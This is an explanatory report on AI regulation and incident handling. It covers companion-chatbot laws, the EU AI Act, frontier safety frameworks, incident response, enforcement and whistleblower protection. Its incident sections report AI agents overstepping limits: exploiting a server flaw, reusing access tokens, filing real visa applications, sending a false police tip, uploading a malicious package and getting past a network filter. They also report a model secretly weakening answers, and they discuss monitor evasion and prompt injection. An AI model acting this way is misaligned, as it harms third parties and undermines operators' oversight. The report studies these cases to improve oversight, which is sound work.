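Washington's remedy comes from its consumer-protection law, which lets a court award up to three times the actual damages, according to Mondaq. Oregon's duties towards minors begin when the operator "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18, which removes much of the advantage of not asking a user's age. But Oregon does not define "additional intervention", which an operator could read as a second, more insistent message or as a duty to have a person step in. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that calling the police in such cases raises its own privacy and safety concerns.

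The remaining laws have the same elements but differ in the details. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require them only for minors. Connecticut uses the same intervals as Washington. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis protocol to users who threaten to harm others, and Georgia extends its protocol to self-harm related to eating disorders. According to WashU Law, the Idaho and Nebraska laws take effect on 1 July 2027.

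A national service will find it easier to build for the strictest state than to maintain a dozen versions. It could satisfy every reminder interval above by reminding all users hourly. More frequent reminders wouldn't resolve the differences in crisis duties, because the service would still have to work out what Oregon means by "intervention".

### What the EU adds, and leaves out

The AI Act has no separate category for companion chatbots. Three of its rules matter most for them.

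Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that materially distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

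A companion chatbot could well break the second prohibition if it tells a 14-year-old that it will suffer when he logs off, and he stops sleeping as a result. The provider need not have intended the harm, because it is enough that the chatbot distorted his behaviour. Article 5 is harder to apply to a chatbot that simply agrees with whatever a despairing user writes. An authority would have to show that this exploited the user's vulnerability and changed what the user did, and both may be difficult to prove from a transcript.

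Article 50, the Act's transparency rule, requires providers to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious from the circumstances. It sets no reminder interval, so one notice at the start could be enough even for a six-hour conversation.

Neither article requires a chatbot to detect suicidal thoughts or mention a hotline. A companion chatbot is not high-risk merely because people confide in it, so Article 9's risk process usually does not apply either. A provider that signed the Code must consider mental health when it looks for risks in a model with systemic risk, but a small company that builds a companion on a licensed model has no such duty. This is the clearest case in which American states require more design work than the EU.

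The EU rule on sexual images, however, is broader. The Omnibus's ban on generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. For a general chatbot with an image tool, much depends on whether such output is reproducible. Suppose a pupil uploads a classmate's photograph and asks the chatbot to remove her clothes. If a prompt that gets past the filter works every time and circulates in a class chat, the output is clearly reproducible. One success in 10,000 attempts would be more debatable. A filter that was reasonable at release may also no longer be reasonable after the classmate complains. Adam's Law also covers sexual deepfakes, but only when the chatbot's user is a child, whereas the EU ban protects the girl in the photograph even if an adult made the request.

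### How companies carry it out

Crisis safeguards usually start with a classifier, a smaller program that scores each message or conversation for signs of distress. If the score is high enough, the service can show a hotline number, hand the conversation to a more careful model or alert a person.

Companies have chosen different combinations of safeguards for teenagers. In 2025, Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers and directed them to expert resources instead, The Independent reported. OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their teenager's. It also began routing some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models and having trained reviewers decide whether to alert a parent when its systems detected acute distress. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Ending these chats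 removes the most direct risk to minors on that service, but it doesn't protect a child who passes as an adult or moves to a service with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This supports the limits on memory and session length in Adam's Law more than it supports periodic notices, because reminding a user after three hours that ChatGPT is a machine does not repair a safeguard that has already stopped working.

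### How often, and how well?

The most useful figures on frequency come from a company. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

Only OpenAI measured this, and it warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. Surveys suggest that young people often bring personal matters to chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 interact with AI and that 37% of its respondents had discussed feelings or personal problems with a chatbot, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026).

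OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. That figure measures how well the model answers, not how many people in danger the classifier finds. Whether an answer meets the standards is also partly a matter of judgment, since the clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

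An independent test found the same difficulty with borderline cases. In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the 9,000 responses with 13 clinicians' ratings of each question's risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous. But they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk, and Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics. Companies have since replaced those models, and single questions don't test the long conversations at issue in the lawsuits.

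Rarity makes false alarms hard to avoid. Take a service with a million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are planning suicide. Suppose its classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 correct alarms

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

Only about 12% of the alarms are correct. If the company cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the share rises to about 57%, but a stricter classifier will usually miss more people who need help.

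Whether 9,985 false alarms are too many depends on how the company responds to each one. A hotline message only briefly annoys a novelist researching a death scene, so a low threshold for showing one is reasonable. A message to parents can reveal a teenager's sexuality or put him in danger at home. Adam's Law reflects this difference by requiring referral in ordinary cases, reserving parental notice for imminent threats, and ruling out notice that risks serious harm to the child. Companies should set a separate threshold for each response, although none of the American laws in the table prescribes an error rate for any response.

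### Checking ages without collecting identities

Stronger protection for minors requires the service to know who is a minor, and better age checks usually need more personal data.

California relies mainly on the operating system or app store to send the chatbot a user's age bracket, so the chatbot company need not see an identity document. This collects little new data, but a child who borrows a parent's phone may appear to be an adult. New York requires more of the chatbot company, which cannot just take a user's word that they are an adult. The company must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

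Estimating age from a face avoids documents but is imprecise near 18. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024 and found an average error of about three years on visa photographs. A service that wants to catch nearly all 17-year-olds must therefore also ask many 20-year-olds for more proof. OpenAI instead predicts age from how people use ChatGPT, and gives them the under-18 version if it is unsure. This spares most users a document check but requires analysing everyone's behaviour to identify children. Adults who refuse further checks lose features, which is easier to justify for simulated romance than for feedback on an essay.

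### Does a hotline message help?

Nearly every state law relies on crisis referrals, but the evidence for them is thin. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a mental-health app, using a classifier to identify users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of these users received referrals to crisis services, but only 21.8% said they were very likely to use them. Common reasons for not using them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

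The treatment group also had a short automated exchange that asked what was keeping them from contacting a crisis service and responded to that reason. Among people who answered a follow-up several hours later, this group used crisis services 23% more than the control group. The results were self-reported, only 41.3% answered the follow-up, and the trial did not measure whether people were safer afterwards. Still, it suggests that a referral works better when it responds to a person's reason for not calling.

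A fixed message with a phone number satisfies the referral element of SB 243 and Article 47, so the legal minimum resembles the weaker version in the trial. Repeating that message may not be enough either. In the Raine case, OpenAI said in its filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If that is correct, the referral feature worked as designed and the conversations still continued. Adam's Law moves a little closer to the better version by letting operators connect a child to a helpline directly from the device. From 2027, California will be able to count the referrals companies issue, but its reports will not show how many people then called.

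## How do AI companies carry out these duties?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, so the company needs someone who will notice the incident, recognise it and have the authority to report it. A January 2026 Mondaq guide for companies' chief lawyers recommends making a single executive responsible for compliance and the accuracy of reports. It also recommends that lawyers review the safety framework, the transparency reports and every incident report, and that the company set up escalation protocols, the rules on who calls whom. The guide suggests that companies define "discover" internally because the statute does not define the word.

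The table follows our invented company's successor model. The company now belongs to a corporation with five billion dollars in revenue. Real companies name their teams differently, but they still need someone to do each of these jobs.

| Stage | Main document | Who prepares it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety framework; risk assessment for the run | Safety team | Senior leaders decide whether to start |
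| During training | Results of quick tests at set points | Evaluation team | Head of research continues or orders a full assessment |
| Use inside the company | Risk summary for Cal OES, usually quarterly | Safety team and lawyers | Chief risk officer decides which staff and agents may use the model |
| Release | System card for the public; model report for the AI Office | Evaluation team, outside testers and lawyers | Chief executive releases the model, restricts it or holds it back |
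| Incident | Record of events; reports to authorities | Incident lead and lawyers | Incident lead stops the agents; the responsible executive sends the notices |
| Recovery | After-action report | Incident lead and researchers | Senior leaders decide whether to resume |

### What four frameworks promise

Senior leaders need to know before a training run which test results would stop it, and the safety framework should list those results. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each one. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, according to Axios.

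| Framework | Main risks covered | Response when a model reaches a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; sabotage by the model | Stronger safeguards, with the reasoning set out in a risk report | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
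| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control | Stronger security for the weights; a written safety case before general release | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | "High": no release until safeguards lower the risk. "Critical": stop development | Senior leadership |

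The thresholds for cyberattacks leave much to the companies' own judgement. OpenAI's High level includes a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Meta's framework describes the automated takeover of a corporate network protected according to best practice. Both resemble the third tier of our invented company, but neither gives a success rate, so a company has to decide whether 12 successes in 100 attempts is enough. In 2025 Anthropic's policy included a promise to keep assessing cyber capabilities but no formal threshold for them.

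Two of the frameworks also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may become less safe. This is a fair objection to a pause by one company. But no company has a significant lead in a close race, so Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest.

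In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A change to its voluntary policy therefore does not automatically change the document that California can enforce. Outsiders who know about both documents can more easily see which promises are legally binding.

### The system card and the release decision

Developers were publishing system cards before any state required transparency reports. Anthropic's card of May 2025 appeared four months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and its chapter on severe risks covered chemical, biological and autonomy tests. The biological tests included a trial of whether the model helps people acquire a weapon, long virology tasks, and an attempt to evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a card like this exceeds the legal minimum.

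A system card can also reveal safeguards that users can't see. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology instead openly redirected the user to a less powerful model. Critics of the hidden weakening objected that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't. The disclosure made that criticism possible, but a user who never read the card would still not know why an answer was poor.

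An AI company can use the same tests for its public system card, its model report to the AI Office and its internal-use summary for Cal OES. Its lawyers should compare all three before the company releases the model. If a risk appears in the confidential report but not in the system card, and later causes harm, the omission will look like concealment.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to report more often on how models behave, including between the releases that system cards cover. The company also publishes risk reports every three to six months.

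### What Anthropic found in October

That report, published on 9 October, described incidents in which Claude models took actions Anthropic had not intended. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, twice obtained public data without paying the fee by using access tokens that the websites gave every visitor.

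The cases that attracted the most attention involved ordinary web forms. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications in all, but the department processed none of them because they were all incomplete.

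In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, and detectives never received it.

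### What counts as a control incident?

A week later, on 16 October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. Their document calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order directs federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

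National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces the two central definitions. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

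These definitions require no injury, deception or risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet them, whereas people argued over whether it counted under SB 53. The visa form incident also fits, since the model moved from a practice environment to a live government process.

It is less clear whether the police tip counts. The instructions told the model not to log in or share personal information, but did not forbid submitting forms. To count the tip, Anthropic would have to say that the model broke an implicit rule against sending false evidence to the police. Few people would reject that rule, but companies will disagree about other unwritten ones. If the tip does count, it was a full incident and a near miss only in the everyday sense, because the model had already crossed the operator's limits by the time the spam filter prevented harm to the investigation.

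The definition leaves out actions caused by an attacker. If a hidden instruction on a web page tells an agent to delete files, the agencies treat the deletion as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot, and the business does lose its files either way. The distinction is still useful for repairs, because an attack calls for keeping attackers' text away from the model, while an action nobody instructed calls for changing the model or its limits. At a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026, *AI Incident Management*) similarly separated attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction.

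### Detection

Suppose our company's successor model maintains the company's servers and uses a password that nobody gave it. To catch this, the company must already have defined what the agent may do. The federal practices call for monitoring at four levels: the model's output and reasoning, the software that gives it tools, the machine it runs on, and the network. The agent must not be able to reach the monitors or alter their logs. The company can also place "canaries", such as a fake password file that no legitimate task requires, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm.

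Live monitoring failed to catch many of the real cases, and companies found them later by searching old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the scale of one such search. If people had read every transcript at a rate of one a minute, working 2,000 hours a year, they would have needed about 4,000 years:

481,000,000 / 60 / 2,000 ≈ 4,000

Software therefore has to do most of the searching, and it finds only what people have set it to look for. Anthropic started in July with its cybersecurity tests, then extended the search to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked first for incidents as severe as those it had already reported, then for milder ones, according to the passage from its report in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). This order makes sense when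 serious intrusions may be under way, but it also helps explain why Anthropic found a false murder tip so late.

### Triage and containment

Whoever responds to the password alarm has to decide how serious it is and which team should handle it. The federal practices recommend severity scoring and drills. It may not be clear yet whether the model acted on its own or followed an attacker's hidden instruction, so the security and safety teams should both start work.

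A single severity score can hide a disagreement about how serious an incident is. Anthropic considered its October cases "significantly less severe" than the summer's from an alignment and security perspective, and wrote that they had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police agreed that their own safeguards had limited the impact, but still objected to a system that presented invented information as though it came from somebody who knew about a homicide. Anthropic was judging what the behaviour revealed about its model, while the police were judging how it could affect an investigation. A company could avoid this problem by scoring these two concerns separately and giving notice if either score is high.

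Companies often cannot wait for that discussion before containing an incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The practices therefore recommend that software automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. People then revoke any passwords the agents obtained, rebuild the compromised machines and search for hidden code or communication channels that could restart the activity. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the shutdown policy should also apply when the monitors go down or someone tampers with them, since our company would otherwise have agents running unwatched for hours.

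Automatic shutdowns will sometimes interrupt harmless and expensive work. If each false alarm stops a training run for a day, managers will soon ask for a less sensitive monitor. It is better to stop one agent when the signal is weak and all similar agents only when it is strong.

### Preserving the evidence

Stopping an agent can destroy the information needed to explain what it did. Under the federal practices, the developer should save the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the network logs. It should also save records of blocked actions, since 30 rejected attempts to open a file are more informative than the one that succeeded. The logs must have reliable timestamps, be protected against alteration and be complete enough to reconstruct each step.

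A sensible order for our company would be to cut the agent's network connection, copy the machine's state, and then shut the machine down. If the same model runs inside a high-risk system in Europe, Article 73 also limits repairs before the provider informs the authorities.

Saving everything can conflict with privacy law, which may require the company to delete customers' personal data contained in a transcript. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these rules before an incident. Lawyers may also worry that a frank internal account will help someone sue. The publication suggests that lawyers direct the investigation where appropriate, so that the company can claim legal privilege over it. Privilege protects frank discussion inside the company, but it can also keep the most useful analysis from victims and regulators. The raw logs should therefore stay separate from the lawyers'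 assessment of them.

### How long did victims wait?

The case with the clearest dates is the fake murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

18 July to 28 September: 72 days until detection

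28 September to 7 October: 9 days until notification

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Eight-ninths of it had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The deadlines in California and New York start only once the company knows of an incident, so even if those laws had covered the tip, they would have affected only the last nine days. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay much more than a tighter legal deadline.

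Sources disagree on the dates of the visa applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, and Hoefer also gives May and August. PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025. According to a White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. PJ Media reports that the company contacted officials on 8 October. On the first set of dates, Anthropic took four to five months to detect the May application and one to two months to detect the rest. If PJ Media is right, it took more than a year to detect the 19. In either case, it notified officials within about two weeks of discovering the incidents.

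OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, according to TechRadar, which lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, among the outside systems that AI agents affected. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to notify Australia. If OpenAI needed 80 days to notice, it should improve its monitoring, but if it knew within a week, it needs a rule requiring staff to report breaches promptly.

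Late notice also hinders the victim's own investigation. An agency that deletes its access logs after 60 days would no longer have the relevant ones on day 84. TechRadar advises organisations to keep such logs longer and to verify an agent's account of its own actions.

The federal practices recommend that the developer tell the victims, including third parties whose systems the agent passed through on the way to its target. Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 requires this. The developer should also share timelines and transcripts with the victim's own responders. After filing any legally required reports, it can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

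On the day of Anthropic's October report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials, said that notifying affected parties and repairing the harm was "not optional". It named no penalty for a company that fails to do so.

### Finding the cause

Most of these incidents had at least two causes, and a company that stops looking after it finds one will fix too little. In the intrusions Anthropic reported in July, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The misconfiguration does not explain why they kept attacking despite signs that the systems were real.

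Anthropic's September assessment found two recurring problems in its models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

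An incident at the UK AI Security Institute supports the view that configuration was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions. However, Mythos 5 was running without its normal cyber safeguards, so the case does not show how often the released product would do the same.

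The October forms had simpler causes. In one test, Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model predicted another confirmation page and submitted the form several times. Clearer instructions would help a little, but a browser tool that blocks the submit button would work whatever the model predicted. It would also follow Article 9, which puts design before warnings. The police tip is another reason to prefer design over instructions, because the instructions in that case listed some forbidden steps but left out the one that mattered.

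The federal practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that developers who use AI to analyse transcripts cross-check the results with models from outside the family that caused the incident. Models with similar training may share a blind spot, such as a tendency to mistake a real website for a simulation.

### The decision to resume

Before a company restarts its agents after an incident, it should rebuild the system from versions it knows to be sound and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It should then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Senior leaders decide whether to resume, and the company records the risk they accept.

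One successful replay is weak evidence. If a monitor catches all of 30 different test incidents, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a monitor catches all 300 incidents in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate falls to about 1%. Few companies have had 300 real incidents, so most need to construct realistic ones. The monitor may perform worse on incidents that nobody thought of.

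Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. If the incident happened during training, penalising only the actions a monitor flags can make matters worse, because the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep the behaviour. The federal practices call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Our company could test whether a repair meets this standard by keeping one monitor out of training and comparing its alarms before and after the repair.

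Companies stopped some work after the summer's incidents. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In October it turned off internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", but it gave no numerical threshold for "reliably".

For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in August. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its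 authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

The shelved release is the clearest sign that incidents affected product decisions. A two-week pause helps only if the company finishes the repairs in that time, whereas a pause tied to a test result lasts until the problem is fixed. SB 53 did not require either company to stop unless the company had promised to in its own framework.

### The same work in a small company

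The provider of our hiring tool may have 20 employees and no incident team. It still needs to name the people who do each job, though one person can do several. The product manager could keep the risk register, an engineer could watch the logs, and the founder could decide on releases after an outside lawyer has read the test report. The engineer should be able to suspend the tool without asking the founder, who may be reluctant to interrupt a customer's hiring round. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) can save time because it includes sample playbooks and a chart that assigns roles. Some of its playbooks, such as those on poisoned training data and prompt injection, deal with attacks, but this provider is more likely to face an update that lowers women's scores unnoticed. Its own playbook should therefore begin with a drop in shortlisting rates and end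 with a call to every affected employer. Because the provider depends on other companies for evidence, its contracts should require employers to report problems within a day and keep records of their hiring outcomes, and require the supplier of any licensed model to announce changes before they take effect.

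## Who checks compliance, and what follows a breach?

A company can keep good logs and appoint an incident lead but still publish a false account of how it tested a model. Whether outsiders find out depends largely on who has the right to inspect the company.

| Regime | Who checks | How they can look inside |
|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | AI Office | Requests for information; its own evaluations of the model, if necessary with access to source code |
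| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documentation, data and tests; source code as a last resort |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general; Cal OES receives reports | The attorney general's general power to issue subpoenas |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | DFS office; attorney general | Filings with DFS, which can require more by making rules; the attorney general's own investigations |
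| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general; independent auditors from 2028 | A yearly audit |

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves began. Suppose our invented company had added only five points to its model's 12% success rate on the network test, which kept the model just below the dangerous tier. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand the raw test results by a set deadline. If the answer is insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The evaluators can get access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. A warning from the scientific panel that advises the office can also lead to an evaluation.

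If those testers break into the simulated network in 25 of 100 attempts, the office has good grounds for the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 requires before it can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk. Under the same article, the office can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are "requests" under the Act, but a company that ignores one risks a fine.

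The Commission took the first of these steps when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in August and November 2026, and it appears to have announced no decision by early December. It can fine a company for a misleading or incomplete answer, but this power helps little if the company does not know what its agents did.

### National authorities

National market surveillance authorities inspect high-risk systems, but they will have little to check until the first of these rules apply in December 2027. An authority could then ask the provider of our ranking tool for its risk register, test reports and training data. It may see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market.

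A rejected applicant can complain to the authority under Article 85, and she does not have to prove that the tool treats women worse in general. This partly makes up for the fact that no outside assessor checks the tool before it is sold, but only if the authority has enough staff to follow up complaints.

### Who looks inside in the three states?

Under SB 53, Cal OES reads what companies send it but has no right to enter their offices or test their models. The attorney general can investigate with subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony, but must ask a court to enforce them if a company resists.

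In New York, the DFS office handles registration, reads risk summaries and incident reports, and reports every year to the governor and legislature, while the attorney general sues over the more serious breaches. Davis Polk points out that the act forbids misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a model but provides no way to enforce that ban. The act's enforcement provisions do cover false statements about whether a developer follows its own framework. But if a developer told New Yorkers that its model could not attack a well-defended network, knowing that it could, the attorney general would have to rely on another law, such as the one on consumer fraud.

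Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit of frontier developers. How much an audit finds depends on how much the auditor examines. Suppose a framework contains 120 promises that an auditor can check, and the developer has broken six of them. If the auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is about two in three:

1 − (100/120 × 99/119 × 98/118 × 97/117 × 96/116 × 95/115) ≈ 0.67

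With 40 promises, it rises to about 92%. A sensible auditor would start with the promises that are hardest for the developer to keep, such as the length of outside testing before a release, rather than choose at random.

### SB 813 and the auditor registry

In September 2026 California adopted two laws on outside checking, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal more with the supply of auditors than with the demand for them.

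AB 1405, as the bill stood in 2025, would create a state registry of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, and anybody could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. The registry would help a company or a court find out who an auditor is and whether others have complained. Enrolment wouldn't show that an auditor can tell a safe model from a dangerous one unless the state also set an examination or a technical standard.

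SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious idea, that the state should approve private organisations to check AI developers. As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, the bill let the attorney general designate these organisations and gave developers they certified a defence in some injury lawsuits. This approach is attractive because private bodies can hire specialists faster than a government department can. But a developer choosing among several certifiers has a reason to pick the most lenient, and a legal defence makes a lenient certificate more valuable. The state therefore has to be willing to withdraw approval from a body whose certified models keep causing harm.

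SB 53 does not require audits, as Mission Local notes, and Adam's Law requires them only for children's chatbots. The frontier companies that hire Californian auditors will therefore mostly be those that want an audit, and they are probably not the ones that need it most.

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also reports that an executive order by Newsom aims to speed up state oversight and calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

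### What a breach can cost

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of 50 billion euros, the maximum is:

50 billion × 0.03 = 1.5 billion euros

California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is one million dollars per violation. New York's is one million for a first violation and three million for each later one. If we treat a euro as a dollar, the same company would have to commit 1,500 violations in California, or 501 in New York, to face a penalty as large as the European maximum. It earns one million in about ten and a half minutes and the European maximum in 11 days.

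These are ceilings, and a first fine in Europe may be far lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The American figures are also uncertain, because SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. When our invented company gave its testers eight days instead of 20, left a serious weakness unrepaired and reported 20 days of testing, it arguably committed three violations, with penalties of up to three million dollars in total. An attorney general might try to count each day the model stayed on sale as another violation, and no court has decided whether the law allows that.

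A fine of a few million dollars will not stop a company from releasing early if it expects to earn a hundred times as much by doing so. In California, the greater threat is what accompanies the fine, such as a public trial, the release of internal emails, and claims by injured people who can use those emails.

For smaller companies, the European rules on high-risk systems cap fines at the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. If the provider of our ranking tool has turnover of four million euros, its maximum fine for breaking the design rules is 120,000 euros, not 15 million. New York's daily penalty for failing to register would be very small for a large developer unless the developer stayed unregistered for years.

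### Why disclosure laws depend on employees

If a company states in its transparency report that its testers had 20 days when they had only eight, nobody outside the company can see the discrepancy, because the proof is in calendars and emails. Cal OES has no inspectors to look for it. The attorney general needs some reason to send a subpoena, and an employee is the most likely person to supply one.

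SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

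If a protected employee is fired and shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. They must pass the reports to their directors and officers every quarter, which makes it hard for a board to claim later that it was not warned.

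SB 53's whistleblower protection covers the engineer who scheduled the eight-day test but not a contractor who carried it out, although developers use many outside testers. It also excludes a sales manager who happens to read the emails, but California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 doesn't protect any of them for going to a newspaper.

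Davis Polk notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. Illinois's law includes protections that start in January 2027. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors, former employees and job applicants. The AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports about providers of general-purpose models.

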